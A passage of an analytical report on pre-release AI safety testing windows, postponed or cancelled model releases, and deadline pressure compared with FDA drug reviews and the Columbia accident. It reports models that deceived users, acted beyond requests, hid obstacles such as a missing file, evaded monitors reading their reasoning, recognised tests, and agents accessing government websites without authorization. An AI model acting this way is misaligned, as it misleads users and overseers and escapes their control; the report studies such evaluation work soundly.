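The UK institute had at most five weekdays to test Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, six for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6, and it reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. Testing time may be declining, but four cases are too few to establish that, and the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 may have had nothing to do with the schedule.

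Selective disclosure could create or hide a trend. Suppose five releases had testing windows of five days and five had windows of 20, for a true average of 12.5 days. If testers always mention a short window, as a caveat to their results, but mention only one of the long ones, the six published windows average 7.5 days. If labs instead advertise every long window and only one short window becomes public, the average is 17.5. Both kinds of selection probably operate, and nobody knows which has the larger effect. METR stressed that it did its o3 work in "only three weeks", while a lab that mentions a long red-teaming campaign has an interest in looking careful.

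The table supports the claim that outside testers often have far less than 20 business days, including for some of the most capable models of their time. It does not establish whether testing time across the industry is rising or falling. The press reports suggest that some undisclosed testing periods are just as short.

More frequent releases also complicate the comparison. A lab that gives testers 10 days for each of six releases a year gives them more time in total than one that gives 20 days for each of two releases. How much this helps depends on whether testers can reuse what they learned from the previous model.

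### From time given to time needed

A testing window shows only how long the lab allowed, so a forecaster who wants to know how long the tests take has to find out whether the testers finished. If they completed everything they planned in a ten-day window, they needed ten days or less. If they stopped with work left, they needed more than ten days, but the record does not show how much more. Statisticians call the second kind of observation censored.

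Leaving out the censored cases, where testers ran out of time, makes the work look quicker than it is. Suppose a lab gives outside testers ten days for each of ten tests. They finish six, in seven days on average, and run out of time on the other four. Counting each unfinished test as ten days raises the average to 8.2 days, which is still too low because those tests needed longer. If testers had the same chance of finishing on every day, the best estimate of the average would be the total time divided by the number of finished tests, or 82/6 ≈ 13.7 days. That assumption is crude, since few evaluations can end on their first day, but the example shows that the simple average can be much too low.

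To use this method, a forecaster has to know what the testers planned, and published records sometimes provide a clue. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on January 26, before the launch on February 5. It has indicated that its testing window was shorter than those dates suggest. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. A forecaster should record this as an unfinished test, although a list of access dates alone would suggest a window of more than a week.

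METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 was also incomplete. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to quickly establish an upper limit on its capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish that limit. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. The public summary does not give the length of the testing period.

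Staffing matters as much as dates. METR published its summary of Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and its observations about Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, so its work on the two models probably overlapped. A team that divides its time equally between two models does only five days of work on each in a ten-day window. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that staffing stays the same as a window gets longer, so that more days mean more expert hours. Outsiders usually can't check this assumption.

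The launch date is even less informative, since a lab may have cut scope to release on time. Staged releases also make the date ambiguous. TNW (2026) reported that OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations first and to paying ChatGPT users within days. A test that finished between those stages would have been in time for the ChatGPT users but too late for the first organizations.

### Whether labs can manage with less time

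Labs can argue that a short testing window is often enough because they have automated much of the testing, they start it on earlier checkpoints, and many releases are small upgrades. They also have a practical reason to want short windows. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that pace, giving outside testers 20 business days with a frozen release candidate would take four of the ten weeks.

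Automation saves time on tests that already exist. OpenAI's automated attacks on Astra, for example, would have taken people much longer, and METR's late rerun for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been hard without automated tasks. But automation shortens only the steps that a lab automates. Suppose an evaluation takes 15 days, with eight spent adapting the tests, three running them and four checking the results by hand. Even if running the tests took no time, the evaluation would take 12 days.

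Evaluators mostly report trouble with the other steps. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build software suited to the particular model or rerun failed tests. Evaluations this short tend to reveal only obvious vulnerabilities. Apollo lacked time to develop experiments, and METR lacked tasks hard enough for Mythos 5. These problems seem to be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

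AI could also help write the new tests, and labs already use it for much of their programming. That would weaken the objection, though someone would have to check that the tests measure what they should. This check matters most if the model being tested helped write them, as when Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluations.

**Earlier checkpoints** have given outsiders useful testing time. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks before release, early enough for Anthropic to act on a serious finding. Ticong reports that the UK institute received Anthropic's systems at several stages of development in 2025 and that its findings led the company to change its defences.

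However, METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version testers receive 20 business days before release may differ too much from the one customers get. This supports the labs' view that a long window doesn't guarantee better evidence, since 20 days with an outdated version can be less useful than five with the release version.

Safeguards are the hardest part to test early because engineers often adjust them last. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem with its protections against misuse for hacking, and that its outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. But the UK institute could not verify the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was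 safe to release. This is a little overstated, since people outside the company took part in the campaigns, although the public learned of their results from OpenAI. An on-time estimate that required independent confirmation would count the work as unfinished at launch, because the institute had not retested the repaired safeguards.

The argument about small upgrades is the most persuasive for releases that really are small. METR could assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks because it mainly had to check whether the model fitted an existing trend. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest that basic access may be enough for a minor update. But a lab does not know how small an upgrade is until somebody has tested it. METR had a similar problem in its own report, where it defined "incremental" development by how much more capable the resulting models would be, a definition it acknowledged was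 circular. It now plans to define such forecasts by inputs such as time and computing power, which it can measure beforehand.

Small changes also accumulate. If each of 12 upgrades makes a model 10% better on some measure, the last model is more than three times as good as the original. A lab that shortens its tests for minor releases should therefore compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

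Labs can also reduce the testing time evaluators need by sharing more information. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Its own tests were secondary, so the ten business days of access understate the evidence it had. METR did not try to estimate how much the model would speed up research.

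METR took up that larger question, which it had left out of the release evaluation, in a separate study that did not depend on a release date. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that AI was making research at the company about 1.9 times as fast. Longer and deeper access allowed METR to reach this answer. But outsiders can check little of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

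## Releases postponed, restricted or cancelled for safety

Keeping a release date can leave little time for testing. In a few cases, labs gave up the date instead. In the best documented cases, OpenAI or Anthropic postponed a release, limited who could use a model, paused training or dropped a model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it that day. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels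 of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that improvement against unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today. Engineers can often fix a misuse filter without changing the model, but training a model to give up sooner to prevent such behavior may remove some of what made it worth releasing. They may need several repair loops to find an acceptable balance.

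The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while the Journal called it a cancellation, and a forecaster should record the two differently. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. If that was the same project under a new number, the work finished between 17 and 47 days late, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. If it was a separate model, the work on GPT-6.1 Astra never finished. Version numbers don't settle the question, because OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card addendum for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, which could lead someone who tracked only the number to conclude that GPT-6.1 came out.

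OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the two new models, of which Sol is the more efficient, with GPT-6 Astra. Both took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

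OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a form of deception that the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "Blocker Deception". The two decisions may still be consistent, since failing to mention a missing file could be much less serious than what GPT-6.1 Astra did. But the comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the company's bar "extremely high", but did not give a score that outsiders could check.

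*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports from the card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. After finding that both models resisted jailbreaks less well, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That would follow if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but the scores alone can't establish whether it does. Even so, the same score is weaker evidence when the model is more likely to recognize the test.

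The day after the cancellation, the AI researcher Fazl Barez warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave the cause in place. Labs need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. A planner should therefore allow time after such a failure to build new tests as well as rerun the old ones.

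One repair to GPT-6.2 Astra has unusually precise dates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

- **October 26:** SecureBio received access.
- **October 30:** It delivered preliminary findings. With OpenAI's separate biological misuse filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening.
- **November 6:** It received updated configurations of the launch candidate.
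- **November 13:** It delivered its final report. An updated variant had refused every request in the test.
- **November 17:** OpenAI released the model.

The fix and the retest took at most two weeks. If the updated variant had also failed, another two-week round would have ended on November 27, ten days after the actual release. OpenAI might then have had to choose between delaying the release and releasing without a working fix. It could still have argued for releasing on time, because every variant with the full production safeguards refused the requests throughout.

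### Releasing a model to fewer people, or later

In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of an open-weight OpenAI model that was due the following week. Anyone who downloads such a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run and modify it without the developer's involvement. Altman said the company needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "We are not yet sure how long it will take us," he wrote in a post quoted in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*.

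OpenAI had more reason than usual to delay its open-weight model because, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* points out, it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If testers find a fault in ChatGPT after launch, by contrast, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model. Leaving a test until after release is therefore much riskier for an open-weight model, and the lab should choose a release date that gives testing a higher chance of finishing on time.

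OpenAI delayed gpt-oss twice in four weeks, but only the second delay, in July, was for safety. Altman attributed the June delay to an unexpected research result. OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks after the planned July date. A forecaster who recorded the delays without their reasons could count both as safety delays.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that could use the model's hacking skills to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic had set no date for a general release, so the model was never officially late. The company later released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public with added misuse filters.

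A restricted release splits the safety work between two dates, much as first internal use does. A lab can also restrict only some of a model's abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An estimate for a release like this needs a date for each group of users and each restricted ability.

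### The training pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. It paused its largest run for longer, restarting it on August 28 once new safety and security requirements were in place. When OpenAI announced this on September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

A training pause may have little effect on the next release. Liu (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Altman said he still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out six days after the large run restarted. For a later model, the pause delays the release candidate and can cut into testing time.

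OpenAI also used the delay to Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards. By September 1, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, so some of it might have come without the extra weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in late September (The Korea Herald, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026). The company had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Japan Today). A pause that ends when executives feel confident has no fixed length, so a planner needs to estimate a range for it. That range will be a guess unless someone writes down which safeguards must exist.

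Anthropic, which had paused some outside hacking evaluations that summer, delayed training in the fall.

### How a six-week delay can shrink to three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced three voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining (the first and usually the largest stage of training) for its next model and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

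Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

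Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) added in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this estimate was probably slightly low.

The difference arises because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. During the delay, staff can look for better training methods, test them on smaller models and keep improving existing models. The January run can use what they learn, and may produce a better model than a November run would have. If the date of dangerous capabilities depends mostly on how fast research accumulates, the pretraining run has what schedulers call float, meaning it can start weeks late without moving that date much.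 Losing two or three days of progress over six weeks is equivalent to research slowing by about 5% to 7% during that time.

The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, postponing full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait keeps each new model from helping to build the next one, so it would recur with every frontier model, while the pretraining delay happens once. For example, if five models in a row each waited 14 days, and other work made up for half of the lost time, the total delay would be 35 days.

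Amodei also proposed that governments initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that this would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months. He assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model. All these figures are medians of wide distributions, so they are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

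The pretraining delay may have been useful despite the two-to-three-day estimate, which measures when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic wanted more time to secure and align one model before training it, and the deadline for that work moved by at least six weeks, which could greatly raise the chance of finishing. The gain is probably worth less than six ordinary weeks, though, since a more capable model may need stronger protections. Lifland also disagrees with Amodei more broadly. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

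Outsiders can't easily check how much of the delay was voluntary. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a false claim. Liu reported that some internet users had similar doubts about OpenAI's August pause and suspected it could become a model for explaining away disappointing training runs. A dated internal plan showing that pretraining was due to start in November would mostly answer the question about Anthropic. The outside evaluators who now have employee-like access there could ask to see one.

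### Whether a rule or a judgment moved the date

| Decision | Previous date | What moved it | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | The following week | A decision to add tests | About three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None announced | A decision to limit access | Cannot be measured |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | None announced | A written rule about "Critical" hacking ability | Unknown |
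| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October | Results below OpenAI's "bar" | Dropped |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Pretraining in November | A newly raised standard | At least six weeks |

Only the GPT-6 Astra delay clearly followed from a rule written in advance. The company began applying its framework's requirements for the Critical level in August and confirmed by September 1 that Astra had reached that level. The rule specified what safeguards had to achieve but not how many days to wait, so people still had to judge when the work was good enough.

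The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is harder to classify. By then OpenAI had alignment tests that could block internal use. The model may have failed one, or executives may have looked at mixed results and decided against a release. Barez welcomed the cancellation but said outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such decisions.

A forecaster needs to know whether a postponement was required by a preset trigger or decided by executives. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model fails its deception tests too late to be fixed before the release date. The chance of a delay is 30% if a preset trigger requires one after any such failure, but 15% if executives decide case by case and postpone half the time. That leaves a 15% chance that the model is released on time with a known fault. The executives' decisions could also depend on a rival's launch or on investors, neither of which appears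 in the test results.

Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure did not decide these cases. OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Altman was due to speak at its annual developer conference. Liu noted that the August pause came while some investors were disappointed with OpenAI's revenue growth. Both decisions were probably costly, which makes it less likely that they were only for show. These cases don't show how often a lab found a smaller problem and kept its release date.

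### Bad schedules and working checks

A lab may postpone a release because planned tests take too long, because the model fails a test, or because the lab adds a requirement. Tests that take too long suggest a bad schedule. A delay after a failed test shows that the test can stop a release, which is its purpose. An added requirement may mean that the lab learned something new, or that it should have included the requirement from the start.

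The public cases fall mostly under the last two causes. GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and OpenAI added tests for its open-weight model. For GPT-6 Astra, a test result triggered extra safeguards, and Anthropic raised its own standard. None of the companies said that a planned evaluation had taken ten days instead of five. Such delays surely happen, since they are common in every kind of project, but a lab that hasn't announced a date can release late without telling anyone. Schedule models are best at predicting this kind of delay, and the public cases barely test those predictions.

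A safety check can also catch a problem that the schedule leaves too little time to fix. Between three days and about a month before the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was dropping the model. If staff first saw the deception shortly before the announcement, the plan probably allowed too little time for retraining and retesting. If they saw it weeks earlier and tried to fix it, the schedule may have been reasonable and the fault unusually hard to fix. Knowing when the model first failed would help distinguish these two cases.

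Even a lab that plans well will miss some release dates if it never waives a safety failure. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, told the Science Media Centre that debating whether OpenAI should have withheld the model was like asking whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. This is a good argument for withholding the model, but a carmaker that discovered the brake problem in the last month before release would still need to examine its testing schedule.

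### Why these cases cannot give a rate

To find how often safety work moves a release, a forecaster would divide the number of releases it moved by the number planned, but outsiders know neither figure. Labs rarely publish a date far in advance. The October plan for GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, became widely known only when the Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned it.

Suppose a lab planned 20 releases and delayed six of them for safety, but outsiders heard about only two. They would estimate the rate of safety delays at 10% when the true rate was 30%. If the lab had also blamed safety for four other delays caused by a server shortage, outsiders would count six and get the right rate by accident.

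Even a complete record would leave the rate uncertain. If safety problems moved three of 20 releases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 38%. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, which they may not be. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra, paused training twice and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months, after a summer of security incidents. The rate may also be changing, so older releases may be a poor guide to current ones. Axios wrote that the August slowdown might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

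The range of 3% to 38% for the chance that a lab drops a model is too wide to improve an estimate much. The release in the worked example had a 75% chance of finishing on time, before accounting for that possibility. Adding a separate 3% chance that the lab drops the model would lower the estimate to about 73%, while a 38% chance would lower it to about 47%. A forecaster inside a lab can narrow the range by recording every internal release date and the reason for each change, including changes to dates that were never public.

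## What deadlines did to safety work in medicine and spaceflight

AI release records are too limited to show whether working to a deadline makes a model less safe. Medicine and spaceflight have better evidence. Researchers have compared hundreds of drugs that US regulators approved under a time limit, and investigators reconstructed how a launch date affected NASA before it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

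### The drug review clock

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. For priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, the deadline is six months after the company submits its application. For other drugs, it was originally 12 months and was shortened to ten in 1997.

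No law requires the FDA to meet its goal for reviewing drugs on time, but missing the goal could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars for staff, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Once a drug's review has passed its deadline, it can no longer count towards the goal, so reviewers have less reason to hurry.

Review deadlines shifted the timing of FDA drug approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used data on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the approval rate in each month of review among drugs still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, the rate for priority drugs in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth and nearly twelve times the rate in the eighth. The sixth month had no such peak before the law that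 set the deadlines. For other drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, though the drop after month 10 was less clear.

### Whether drugs approved at the deadline were less safe

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA responded that it could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an agency official, added that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group would be small and its drugs perhaps unusual.

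Carpenter and new co-authors published a further analysis in 2012 that covered a longer period. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, they compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at any other time. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Problem after approval | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
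| New black-box warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 5% of the other drugs later received a black-box warning, a ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of the deadline drugs did. The result for dosage forms could easily be due to chance, and a manufacturer may also drop a dosage form because few people buy it.

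FDA reviewers settle a drug's label and consult outside advisers near the end of a review, and some told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them rush this work. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that rushing may have led to worse warnings and instructions on labels, but they did not test this directly. They found that drugs approved near the deadline were less likely to have gone before an advisory committee, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

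Difficult drugs could produce the same pattern without any rushing, if they take reviewers the full time and also cause more harm. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. They also matched deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. These steps reduce the problem but can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The main analysis also groups early and late approvals together. Comparing the deadline drugs only with those approved just after the deadline would be a useful check, since many difficult drugs should run late.

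Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the 2012 results in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables, factors that could affect both the timing of approval and later safety. After correcting the data and adding such variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between the two. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed a 2008 letter challenging the original study, so both sides had already taken positions.

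A later study led by Nicholas Downing, reported in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, found a similar pattern in 222 new treatments followed for a median of 11.7 years. Those approved within 60 days of the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). A BMJ summary puts only 52 of the treatments, less than a quarter, in that group. This is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two counts may cover different drugs or use different deadlines.

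Downing's study also shows why the ratio of 6.92 for withdrawals is unreliable. Manufacturers withdrew only three of the 222 treatments. If two of the three were among the 52 approved near the deadline, the withdrawal rate would be about 6.5 times as high for that group as for the rest. If correcting an approval date moved one of those two drugs to the other group, the ratio would fall to 1.7. The ratio of 1.9 is based on 123 safety events, mostly new warnings, so it is a better guide to the size of any effect.

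Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied dates that carry no formal penalty. Regulators in the US, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea together gave almost 19% of their drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. In the US and Europe, where the researchers had safety data, drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects. The December estimate was only weakly significant for the US but stronger for Europe. Drugs approved in the last ten days of any month showed a similar increase in both places.

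Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drugs approved in December were more novel, or that companies timed their applications to get a December review. They suggest that regulators were trying to finish pending reviews before the holidays. Widely used drugs attract more reports, but the US results held when the researchers controlled for this.

Deadlines clearly cause approvals to bunch. The evidence that drugs approved in the rush are less safe is weaker, but it doesn't depend entirely on the disputed records, because it comes from more than one data set and two types of deadline. A modest increase in later problems seems more likely than none. That would not make the deadlines a mistake, since average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and some patients benefited from getting drugs sooner.

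### Columbia and the space station date

On January 16, 2003, 81.9 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing. Columbia broke apart on February 1, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the physical cause to the foam and also examines a launch planned for more than a year later.

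Another shuttle was due to carry a section called Node 2 to the International Space Station on February 19, 2004, completing the station's American core. The date came from planning in 2001, when managers considered it realistic. The station was late and over budget, and NASA feared losing support from the White House and Congress if it missed the date. By late summer 2002, flights had been delayed but NASA had kept the date, which left ten flights to prepare and launch in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day.

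The shuttle and station managers briefed NASA's administrator every month on the days of margin left before the Node 2 launch. Their charts marked each event that used up margin and each action that restored some of it. Some of those actions added labor, such as work over the winter holidays and a planned third shift. Others cut the scope of the work. The station program reduced the extent of some tests, and the shuttle program's chart lists "Reduced Structural Inspection Requirements". The total margin alone did not show whether NASA had gained days by adding labor or by checking less.

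By December 2002, the shuttle Endeavour was on the critical path, with no spare processing days before any of its three remaining flights. In their own summary, managers estimated that Node 2 would most probably launch between March 19 and April 19, one to two months late, but they kept the target of February 19. The board concluded that they were accepting more risk for "a schedule that probably could not be met". NASA had not yet adopted its confidence-level policy, but its managers already knew without a simulation that the date was unlikely.

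Foam had come off the same part of the tank in October 2002, on a flight by the shuttle Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have required someone to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had given that classification to every earlier loss of foam they knew of from that spot. This time they instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, which could be finished after the next launch. It was due on December 5, and the next shuttle was scheduled for November 10. The due date later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

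At the review for the November flight, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the foam would stay on, but it had left three earlier foam losses out of its calculation. The board put the chance of a foam loss at about 10% per flight, based on seven losses in 72 flights with adequate pictures. The seven include Columbia's foam loss and two that NASA had overlooked, but the other four alone give a rate of nearly 6%. Over ten flights, a 1% risk per flight means about a 10% chance of at least one loss, while a 10% risk means about 65%.

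### What the board could and could not show

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had strong evidence. Its *Executive Summary* reports more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews. The charts and emails show that NASA worked to a fixed date, ran out of schedule margin and expected to be late, and that managers worried about how the foam strike on Columbia would affect the next launch. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's flight, wrote in an email that the earlier argument for flying with foam losses "was lousy then and still is".

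The board inferred that the date had influenced the decisions about foam, though its formal finding is that schedule pressure "may have begun to influence" managers, including in their handling of the October strike. The inference is plausible because delaying the November flight would have endangered the Node 2 date. A delay would also have kept a station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit, which gave managers another reason to launch.

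*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the accident board's chairman, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it. The board sided with the workers, so an outsider who had asked only managers whether the deadline was affecting safety would have got the wrong answer.

NASA had tolerated foam losses long before it set the 2004 date for Node 2, so the schedule cannot be the whole explanation. In 1992, two days before the next flight, one office closed an investigation of a large foam loss by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". The board describes years in which each safe landing made the next foam strike seem more normal. Managers might still have launched Columbia without the 2004 date, but it gave them another reason not to stop.

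The board recommended that NASA regularly check whether its deadlines were adding risk. Three years after the accident, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* reported that the agency had again delivered a redesigned fuel tank before finishing the tests meant to show it was safe.

### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Lab executives set most release dates themselves and can usually move them. Their dates are therefore less binding than the FDA's review deadlines, which are tied to money, or NASA's Node 2 date, which had become a test of the agency's credibility. But the December approvals suggest that people may rush to meet a date even when nobody will punish them for missing it, so calling a release date a target may not remove the pressure.

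The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and its reviewers don't work for the company selling it. At NASA, the organization that wanted to launch also certified that the launch was safe. AI labs are closer to NASA, since they don't need a US regulator's approval to release a model, and even under the EU's code, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. The drug studies therefore measure the effect of deadline pressure on reviewers who are more independent than a lab's own staff. The effect at a lab could be larger, but a lab is also freer to postpone a release.

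Harm from a rushed drug approval can take years to appear. Among treatments in Downing's study that had a safety event, the median time from approval to the first one was 4.2 years. Columbia broke up 16 days after launch. The delay varies more for AI faults. Users may find a jailbreak within hours, but nobody may ever trace a cyberattack to the model that helped plan it. Labs also replace models within months, so a slow-developing fault may surface only after most customers have switched to a newer model.

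A lab can usually repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, much as regulators can change a drug's label or take the drug off the market. A missed test is therefore less serious than it was for Columbia, whose crew was already in orbit when engineers noticed the foam strike. But a lab can't recall open weights, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm it has already done to customers or inside the lab.

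The number of cases also differs. Researchers could study hundreds of drugs, each judged under a similar process. The board could explain the Columbia accident in great detail, but a single accident can't show how often schedule pressure leads to harm. AI has more releases than the shuttle had accidents, but labs change their models and tests so quickly that few releases are alike.

### A study that would answer the question for AI

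A better study would start before each release. The lab would give an outside group a dated copy of its finish criteria, the planned and actual hours for each test, the version tested, and every item still open or waived at launch. It would also record changes to the release date and the reasons for them. The records should include cancelled releases. The drug researchers lacked the equivalent data because the FDA did not consistently provide data on drugs it had not approved.

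The outside group would then look for faults the same way each time. For example, a team could spend 200 hours attacking each model in the first 90 days after its release, without knowing how long the lab had tested it. Counting public complaints instead would make popular models look worse, just as widely used drugs attract more reports. Two people should separately rate each fault on a severity scale fixed in advance, and the group should publish the data so that critics can check it. The drug dispute has lasted so long partly because the two sides did not agree on the underlying records.

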